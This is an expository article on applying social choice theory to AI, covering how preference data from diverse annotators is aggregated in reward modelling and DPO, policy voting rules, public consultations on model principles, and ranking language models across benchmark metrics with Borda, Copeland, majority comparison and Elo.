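Everyone likes a summary less the further it is from their favourite length. The medium summary beats each of the others by two types to one, but has the lowest average reward. Shirali and colleagues call its success under Borda "mediocrity promotion", which is fair only if a reward of 4 for the first two types is really worth four times as much as a reward of 1 for the third.

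### Can comparisons reveal the average reward?

Even if a developer accepts the average reward as the goal, ordinary preference data doesn't show which response has the highest average, because it records how many people chose each response without linking the choices made by the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with two or more types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from such data. Siththaranjan and colleagues, and later Procaccia and colleagues, had proved narrower versions of this result.

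Two populations can choose A equally often but differ on which option has the higher average reward. In a hypothetical uniform population, everyone's reward for B is 0.05 points higher than for A. In a hypothetical divided population, 30% of people have a reward for A that is 6 points higher than for B, and the other 70% have a reward for B that is 1 point higher than for A. About 48.8% of choices favour A in both populations, but the average reward is higher for B in the uniform population and 1.1 points higher for A in the divided one.

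A second comparison from each annotator helps tell these populations apart. If people judge the same pair twice with independent errors, 24% of the uniform population choose A both times, compared with 35% of the divided population. Real annotators might remember their first answer, so Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person and use it to predict these joint choices.

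They use the predictions to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Like reward-model training, DPO favours responses with high Borda scores. The correction estimates how much people's reward differences vary and uses this estimate to adjust the predicted choices. In a small simulation with three types, DPO favoured a compromise with a lower average reward than two other options, and the correction moved the policy towards those two.

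The correction is an approximation that works best when people differ only moderately. In the divided population, the average difference of 1.1 alone predicts that 75% of choices favour A. The corrected formula, using the exact variance, predicts 27%. The true figure is 49%, so the correction overshoots and its prediction is only slightly closer.

A developer who knows everyone's type can recover the total reward exactly by having one person of each type judge every pair and training only on the pairs where they all agree. The odds that they agree on A instead of B are the product of their individual odds, and multiplying odds adds reward differences. If the three reward models in the example were types of annotator, all three would choose A 6.4% of the time and all three would choose B 6.4% of the time, which matches A and B having equal total rewards.

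The other 87% of those comparisons would go to waste. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no method that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer with enough data can avoid this. They tested the method on Llama-3-8B with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for policies. They got the labels by resampling the simulated users' choices until all three agreed, which would be slow and expensive with real people.

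They also suggest the more practical method of training one reward model per type and averaging the scores. Other kinds of data could also help. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under some structural assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two can reveal almost everything about how rewards vary across a population. How long someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

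Shirali and colleagues compared Borda count with average reward using Pew Research Center survey data. In one question, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle, choosing from four options that ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers treated Republicans, Democrats and people who lean towards neither party as three types. The third option was the Borda winner, but the fourth had the highest average reward. Across 1,519 survey questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking on 306 and the top option on 136. These changes don't affect the average reward. However, the researchers inferred each group's rewards from how its answers were divided, so a "strong" preference here is one that many members of a group share.

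### Voting over policies

A developer can also let stakeholders rank whole policies instead of single responses. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study a system whose actions move it between states over time. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then fill a many-sided shape, and a policy's rank for a stakeholder is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies the stakeholder likes less. Changing the unit or zero point of a stakeholder's rewards does not affect this rank.

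Standard voting rules then apply. Borda chooses the policy with the highest total rank. The *max-quantile* rule chooses the policy whose lowest rank from any stakeholder is highest. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of stakeholders, there is always a policy that every stakeholder ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of the alternatives.

For the three reward models, the possible policies form a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. The max-quantile rule picks the equal mixture of A, B and C, which each model ranks above exactly half of the policies. Under Borda, three unequal mixtures tie for first. One of them gives A 25% of the time and B 75%, and the third model ranks it above only 3% of the policies.

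Alamdari and colleagues compared six rules in a simulation where a single inspector monitors five warehouses, and each stakeholder wants to prevent incidents at some of them. The table covers the version with five stakeholders, one per warehouse. The Gini index measures inequality between stakeholders, so lower is better. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of their outcomes, so higher is better. Both use outcomes rescaled to between 0 and 1.

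| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Worst case | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Approval of the top 20% of policies | 0.123 | 0.519 |
| Approval of the top 10% of policies | 0.079 | 0.529 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

The gap between the sum and the voting rules is weaker evidence for the voting rules than it seems. The researchers gave the stakeholders randomly different reward scales, which distort the sum and the worst-case rule, and then measured success on rescaled outcomes. They didn't test a normalised sum, which would have been the natural competitor.

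Measuring rank by volume also brings back the problem of near-duplicates. If the developer adds several reworded refusals as separate actions, policies that usually refuse fill more of the space, which changes every stakeholder's ranks. For a language model, the space of policies is far too large to measure this way without drastic simplification.

### When several models train together

Rewards are sometimes combined only implicitly. For example, institutions that can't share data may each train their own model while observing how the others' models behave. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, asks which aggregation rule this process amounts to.

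In each round, every agent improves its policy according to its own preferences, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The agent judges a response by how often it beats responses from a challenger. The reference and the challenger can each be fixed or an average of the policies the agent observes, which gives four set-ups.

The agents all converge on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards only when the reference is an average and the challenger is fixed. An agent's weight is π/β, where π is its long-run share of the network's attention and β is the strength of its penalty. An agent's π is large if widely observed agents observe it. Halving an agent's β doubles its weight, and doubling the rewards in a model that only it can see has the same effect. An institution could take over the outcome this way without anyone else noticing a change in how it ranks the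 responses.

Vojnović gives an example in which the choice of challenger changes the winner. A central agent with a quarter of the influence prefers response X by 6 points, and two others, who share the rest, prefer Y by 1 point. All have the same β. With a fixed challenger, X wins because 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 is more than 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If the challenger is also an average, only the probabilities of winning comparisons count. The central agent prefers X with a probability near 1, which is at most 0.5 above an even chance, so X gets at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The other two prefer Y with a probability of 0.73, so Y gets 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 and wins. If every agent keeps a fixed reference, they generally never agree.

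Vojnović also tested the weighted sum with three copies of a small language model, each trained towards a different quality that people had rated in the HelpSteer2 dataset. On prompts where the weighted and unweighted sums disagree, the combined policy after 25 rounds favoured the response predicted by the weighted sum 94% of the time in one configuration and 93% in the other. But one agent had more weight than the other two together, and those two had equal weights, so the sums can disagree only when the weighted sum matches the dominant agent's preference. The percentages are therefore equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the combined policy just followed that agent. The speed of convergence is better evidence because it rose with the predicted margin, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.77.

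### Does there have to be a single answer?

A developer could avoid much of this by keeping several reward models. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small ensemble so that the share of models preferring one response to another matches the share of annotators who do. Each model ranks responses consistently, but the ensemble can reproduce a cycle in the annotators' majority preferences.

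For the thirteen annotators, an ensemble could match the votes exactly with the three rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, weighted 6, 5 and 2. The votes for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 8 + 11 + 7 = 26, or two per annotator. No ranking agrees with all three comparisons, and only those three rankings agree with two, so no other mix fits. Usually, more than one mix fits the votes. If every pair splits evenly, for example, half the annotators might rank A, B, C and half C, B, A, or half might rank B, A, C and half C, A, B. An ensemble can therefore match the votes exactly using rankings that no annotator holds.

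The developer then has to decide how to use the ensemble. The system can show several responses side by side, write a consensus statement, pick a model at random for each request, or use the model that best fits the user. These options work well for creative writing or contested opinions. But for the medicines question, showing a refusal next to a full answer still gives the user the full answer.

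*Personalisation* gives each user their own reward. Few users provide enough comparisons to train a separate model, so developers typically represent each user's reward as a mixture of shared components and estimate the mixture from a handful of the user's choices. Users then don't have to compromise over tone, length or level of detail, where satisfying one user's preference doesn't harm others.

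Personalising models to each user doesn't work when a response affects other people. A user who wants to poison someone would get the most permissive model, while the potential victim would have no say. Shirali and colleagues also prefer a single policy when the system can't tell what type of user it is serving, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit personalisation. Setting that limit is a collective decision, so it also needs an aggregation rule.

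The same is true of a written specification or constitution, a set of principles that a developer uses to train one model for all its users. Conitzer and colleagues point out that somebody must decide who contributes to a constitution and how to combine the contributors' views. They quote Anthropic's researchers, who said they wrote their first constitution "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

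### How public consultations combine views

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online platform that sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes. The organisers selected principles using a Polis measure called group-aware consensus, which roughly multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement.

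This is a form of Nash welfare with opinion groups in place of reward models. With two groups, a statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49, while one that 95% of one group and 45% of the other support scores 0.43, although the average support is the same. Shares of agreement give every group the same scale and a natural zero point, which avoids the problems with reward models' scales. But the measure ignores how strongly people agree, and a small group has as much influence on the product as a large one. The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups.

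In 2025, OpenAI instead asked about 1,000 people from several countries to rank responses to contested prompts and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI considered changes to the document and decided which ones to adopt, without a voting rule that bound it to follow the public's rankings.

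## Ranking AI models across several metrics

A comparison of trained models can treat each metric or task as a voter that ranks the models. Metrics supply numerical scores as well, which a benchmark's designers can add up. The designers also choose the voters by deciding which metrics and tasks to include.

### Averages, win rates, majorities and ratings

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes *cardinal* benchmarks, which combine scores, from *ordinal* ones, which use only each task's ranking of the models. Cardinal benchmarks usually average the scores. This makes sense if every score is a percentage of correct answers, but it is harder to justify if the metrics have different units.

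For example, Gordienko and colleagues give these scores for the three models that form a majority cycle on HELM MMLU's formal logic questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy is better, as are lower time and length, so one could score each model by subtracting time and length from accuracy. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then tie at −1.01, ahead of Qwen1.5. But changing the unit of just one metric can change the winner. GPT-4 wins if accuracy is in percentage points, Qwen1.5 wins if time is in milliseconds, and GPT-3.5 wins if length is in bits.

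Ordinal methods avoid this problem. The *mean win rate* is the share of comparisons a model wins against the other models across all metrics or tasks. It ranks models in the same order as the Borda count. Here each model wins three of its six comparisons, so all three tie, while majority comparison produces the cycle.

Rankings don't show how small a difference can be. MMLU's questions are multiple-choice, so a reply can be a single letter. Qwen1.5's replies are one byte longer than GPT-3.5's, and a majority vote across the metrics gives that byte as much weight as GPT-4's 25-point lead over GPT-3.5 in accuracy. The cycle is real, but few people choosing a model would care about reply length, one of its three metrics.

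Leaderboards built from head-to-head contests often use *Elo*, a rating system from chess. It predicts that player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i)/400)).

Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares Elo with majority voting in an invented pentathlon. Agent A finishes ahead of B in four of the five events, and C finishes ahead of each of them in three, so C is the Condorcet winner. But A and C each win six of their ten comparisons, so they tie on mean win rate and get the same Elo rating.

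Near-duplicates can also distort Elo's predictions. In another of their examples, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only about 63% of the time, because the many close contests with B outweigh the contests between A and C.

Benchmarks use different methods. In 2024, Zhang and Hardt listed GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and the Open LLM Leaderboard as benchmarks that average scores. HELM and BigCode used mean win rate. AgentBench, which tests language models on tasks such as operating a database, divided each score by the average score on that task before combining them. In 2026, Gordienko and colleagues still described the plain average as the prevailing approach. But they reported growing use of Borda, for example in MTEB, a text-embedding benchmark that Zhang and Hardt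 had listed as averaging scores.

### How often metrics produce a consistent ranking

Gordienko and colleagues tested whether the metrics in HELM MMLU have the kind of structure that rules out cycles. They used six metrics: response time, response length, and four variants of accuracy that differ in how much extra text or formatting they allow around the right answer. They formed all 42 possible sets of three or more metrics.

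They combined these with 83 sets of models. They picked 23 by hand to resemble common comparisons, such as those between models from one company, and drew the other 60 at random. Each set contained three to nine models. This gave 3,486 settings, each with one profile per subject, or 198,702 profiles in total.

Single-peakedness is plausible for some combinations of metrics. If models are ordered from small to large, the speed ranking may peak at the small end and the accuracy ranking further along. Group separability can hold when some models are worse than the rest on every metric.

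The third condition they tested was *distance restriction*. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of models that they put in opposite orders. A profile is distance-restricted to degree 1 if no two metrics disagree on more than one pair. Any disagreement must then be over the same two neighbouring models, because two metrics that each differed from a third on a different pair would differ from each other on two pairs. Majority voting can't produce a cycle when only that one pair is in dispute. A limit of 2 would allow cycles, because the three rankings in the formal logic cycle are each at distance 2 from the others.

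The table shows how often each condition held on all 57 subjects.

| Condition | All settings | Accuracy metrics only | With time or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Distance-restricted to degree 1 | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

All the distance-restricted settings also met the other two conditions, because strict rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbours are always single-peaked and group-separable. Distance restriction is still useful because, unlike the other two conditions, it guarantees a consistent result, possibly with a tie, when the number of metrics is even.

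Within individual subjects, majorities gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. Most of that advantage probably comes from including four versions of accuracy. In 32 of the 42 metric sets, the accuracy metrics outnumber time and length. If the accuracy metrics in those sets all rank the models the same way, they decide every comparison, and the majority ranking is the accuracy ranking.

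The results for sets of three metrics support this explanation.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy metrics, plus time or length | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy metric, time and length | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The last row covers the sets whose metrics really measure different things. Gordienko and colleagues give a single-peakedness rate of 46.1% for random rankings of the same sizes, compared with 39.79% for these metrics. They don't give the matching figure for consistent majorities, but weighting the rates for random rankings by the sizes of the 83 model sets gives about 82%, slightly above the observed 80.84%. So when accuracy competes with both time and length, these metrics produce a consistent ranking about as often as random rankings do.

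Tie-breaking also matters, because models often have equal scores and putting tied models in alphabetical order makes the tied metrics agree with each other. Breaking ties at random instead reduced the share of settings that were single-peaked on every subject from 40.9% to 30.3%.

With three metrics, increasing the number of models from three to nine reduced the share of single-peaked profiles from 92.6% to 22.6%, and the share with consistent majorities from 98.3% to 80.0%. Public leaderboards are often larger still, with dozens of models. The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

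### Why most subjects still contain a cycle

Gordienko and colleagues also report majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, or 89%. This is compatible with the finding that majorities were consistent in 93.65% of profiles, because the two figures measure different things.

The first figure comes from a search for at least one cycle in each subject. For every set of three metrics from a list of six, the researchers looked for any three models that formed a majority cycle. There are 20 ways to choose three metrics from six and 1,540 ways to choose three models from 22, so each subject had up to 30,800 combinations. If only one in a thousand formed a cycle, a subject would still contain about 31 cycles.

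The second figure is the share of fixed comparisons that gave a consistent ranking, and 60 of the 83 model sets had only three or four models. The metrics differed too. The search used one accuracy metric instead of four and added the number of output tokens and two measures of the probability a model assigns to text. It therefore had fewer near-duplicate metrics that could outvote the rest.

Majority cycles are therefore rare in comparisons of three particular models, but some are likely in the majority results for every pair on a large leaderboard.

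### When adding a model changes the ranking

Mean win rate always produces a ranking, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models on each subject, ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a model whose addition reversed the order of two of the original 15.

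When a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 models was added to the ranking on the high school world history questions, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus by one place on time and left GPT-3.5's place unchanged. Majority comparison would have kept those two models in the same order, since nothing about them had changed.

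Zhang and Hardt give an example in which four tasks rank three models X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. If a model earns a win each time it ranks above another model on a task, X and Y tie with ten wins each. If Y′ is added and every task ranks it immediately below Y, Y gains nine wins and X gains six, so Y leads by 19 to 16. (The paper prints 17 for X, which doesn't affect the order.) A company could therefore move Y ahead of X by entering a slightly worse version of Y, even though X does better than Y on six of the nine tasks.

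A company can also influence the tasks' rankings by training on the benchmark's datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats this as a form of bribery, in which the company pays to move its model up in particular rankings. The paper proves that finding the cheapest way to do this successfully is NP-hard under Borda and mean win rate. This is little protection in practice, because any plan that works is enough for the company. Under majority comparison on 57 subjects, for example, a model that comes first on any 29 beats every rival.

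### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt argue that a benchmark can't be both diverse and stable. They measure diversity by how much the tasks' rankings disagree, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to about 1 for random ones. They measure instability by searching for the change that should be irrelevant but alters the final ranking most.

Ordinal benchmarks can be tested by adding weaker models and seeing whether the top 20% change order. For cardinal benchmarks, the test is to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which should shrink the gaps between models on that task without changing their order.

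The tests covered seven cardinal benchmarks and eleven ordinal ones. The table gives the results for three of the cardinal benchmarks, with the largest move shown as a share of the greatest possible change in rank.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

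Diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96 across the cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 across the ordinal ones, where the researchers had to fill in missing scores to calculate diversity. On more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the top models at least half the length of the list. *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package from the research group Social Foundations of Computation, calculates both measures.

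The trade-off for cardinal benchmarks follows almost directly from the definitions. Shrinking the gaps between models' scores on a task has the same effect on the average as giving the task less weight. Zhang and Hardt's search could shrink a task's gaps to about 1% of their original size, so it could make almost any single task dominate the ranking. Changing the weights makes little difference when the tasks agree but a large one when they disagree. The result is therefore better evidence that the weights matter than that benchmarks are vulnerable to the noise they are likely to encounter.

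The milder test is more useful. When every task had to keep at least half of its original score gaps between models, the search still reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one of the 100 models about 45 places. A designer could easily defend giving one task twice the weight of another, so a ranking this sensitive depends heavily on the designer's judgement.

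Newer benchmarks may agree with each other more than older ones do. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 systems on more than 50 benchmarks for AI agents. A single underlying factor explained 67.1% of the variation across benchmarks but only 32.0% across individual tasks. Some of that difference probably comes from randomness in individual task results. The figures suggest that one overall ranking captures all but about a third of the variation across these benchmarks, though they don't show how often majorities form cycles.

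### Using voting rules to evaluate agents

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter, whatever units it is scored in. They tested nine voting rules on existing results, starting with those of eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games. No two games produced the same ranking of the agents, but the agent Rainbow was the Condorcet winner and came first under all nine rules. Only A3C changed position relative to the others when the rule changed. Rankings can therefore differ a great deal across tasks without producing a cycle at the top.

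In AgentBench's results for 25 language models on eight tasks, GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner and again came first under every rule. Lanctot and colleagues ranked the others using an iterated version of maximal lotteries. It finds the maximal lottery, removes every model with a positive probability, and repeats with the remaining models.

Each of the first six rounds removed one model, the Condorcet winner among those remaining. The seventh gave two models probabilities of 0.56 and 0.43. The procedure therefore shows where the order is clear and where several models belong on the same level. Average scores can hide this distinction. The sixth model's average was only 0.07 higher than that of one of the two models on the next level, but majority comparison clearly separated them.

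By contrast, *Nash averaging*, an earlier method, weights tasks according to a game between agents and tasks, in which an opponent picks tasks to keep scores low. A few tasks can therefore get all the weight. On the Atari results, Nash averaging used four of the 54 games. On AgentBench, it used two of the eight tasks and gave 86.5% of the weight to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first. GPT-4 then tied with GPT-3.5.

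Lanctot and colleagues tested ranking methods against real outcomes in the board game Diplomacy. They ranked 52,958 people using about 28,000 seven-player games, then checked how well the rankings predicted the results of 3,000 other games. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the games. Copeland had the lowest error and did significantly better than Elo, while Borda did significantly worse than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that Copeland may have an advantage because its scores don't also have to predict the probability of winning each contest.

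Another possible reason is that the average player appeared in only about four games, so most pairs never met. Copeland counts those pairs as ties, which keeps players with few games near the middle. Copeland would lose this advantage on a benchmark where every model attempts every task.

Voting rules also differ in how often they leave ties. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), an earlier application of voting rules to benchmarks, found few or no ties under Borda and Copeland but many under minimax and plurality. Copeland and minimax were less sensitive than averaging to drops in a system's scores.

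### A procedure that can end in a shortlist

Gordienko and colleagues recommend a procedure for benchmark designers. For each dataset, designers turn every metric into a ranking of the models and test whether the rankings are single-peaked, group-separable or distance-restricted. If every dataset passes, they use the majority rankings. If not, they take these steps:

1. Count the majorities anyway, and report the ranking if it is consistent.
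2. If it isn't, check whether one model beats every other.
3. If none does, publish the Smith set as a shortlist, together with the conflicting comparisons inside it. The choice from the shortlist can then depend on the application, for example by taking the most accurate model.

The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent ranking, so a dataset that fails the first test may still pass a later one. The experiments applied the procedure to HELM MMLU, with accuracy, time and length as the metrics, and to two collections of results for older kinds of machine-learning model. Of these, PMLB combines accuracy with two measures of robustness, and OpenML combines accuracy with training time and prediction time.

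| Benchmark | Profiles | Meet a condition | Consistent majority ranking | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

On OpenML, only 4 of the 80 datasets met a condition, but 40 had a consistent ranking. Another 21 had a Condorcet winner but no consistent ranking. In 18 of the remaining 19, the Smith set was smaller than the full list of seven models, so the procedure could still rule out at least one model.

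Since designers already have every metric's full ranking, they could skip the first test and start by counting the majorities.

The procedure also checks whether small changes would alter the result. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the questions in the 3,825 HELM MMLU profiles that had a consistent ranking. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. A busy server could easily change a model's response time by 5%, and changes of up to that size in each model's time could dislodge the winner in about 8% of profiles and alter the ranking in about 19%.

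These results are for one dataset at a time. To get an overall ranking, the designers have to combine the rankings from all 57 subjects. Gordienko and colleagues choose the most central ranking, using a generalisation of the median. This second step also aggregates rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. Majority comparison may satisfy IIA on every subject, but the overall ranking can still violate it unless the subjects' rankings have some special structure too.

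### When to publish something other than one ranking

A consistent ranking can still be a poor guide. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from questions about human aging in which each metric ranks a different model first, but the profile is single-peaked.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) | Majority rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 | 1 |
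| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 | 2 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 | 3 |

The most accurate model ranks last. GPT-3.5 makes about two-thirds more mistakes but ranks above it because GPT-3.5 is a tenth of a second faster and its average reply is a hundredth of a byte shorter. The ranking has all the properties that the theorems guarantee, but it would mislead most people who need correct answers.

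Giving accuracy more weight doesn't solve this. Suppose there are three metrics and no ties. If no metric has more than half the total weight, any two still outweigh the third, as they would with equal weights. If accuracy has more than half, it alone determines every comparison. Majority comparison therefore can't treat accuracy as somewhat more important than speed. A weighted average can, but its designers have to specify how many seconds a percentage point of accuracy is worth.

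A single ranking is easiest to defend when the metrics all measure the same quality, as the four accuracy metrics do. If the designers add metrics for other qualities, they should still count near-duplicates as one metric, or the duplicated quality will decide every vote.

A shortlist is better than a ranking when majority comparisons among the top models form a cycle, or when resampling the questions often changes the winner. The top models may then have no defensible order, but readers who see them ranked will assume there is one. The shortlist should also show which model is better on which metric, because readers need this to choose between them.

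Separate scores are better when users want different things. Someone building a voice assistant may need an answer within half a second, while someone checking legal documents can wait a minute for a more accurate one. Each can set a minimum standard on one metric and rank the remaining models by another, which they can't do if the benchmark publishes only each model's overall rank. Separate scores are especially important for safety tests, because a model's speed and accuracy can outweigh its dangerous behaviour in both averages and majority votes.
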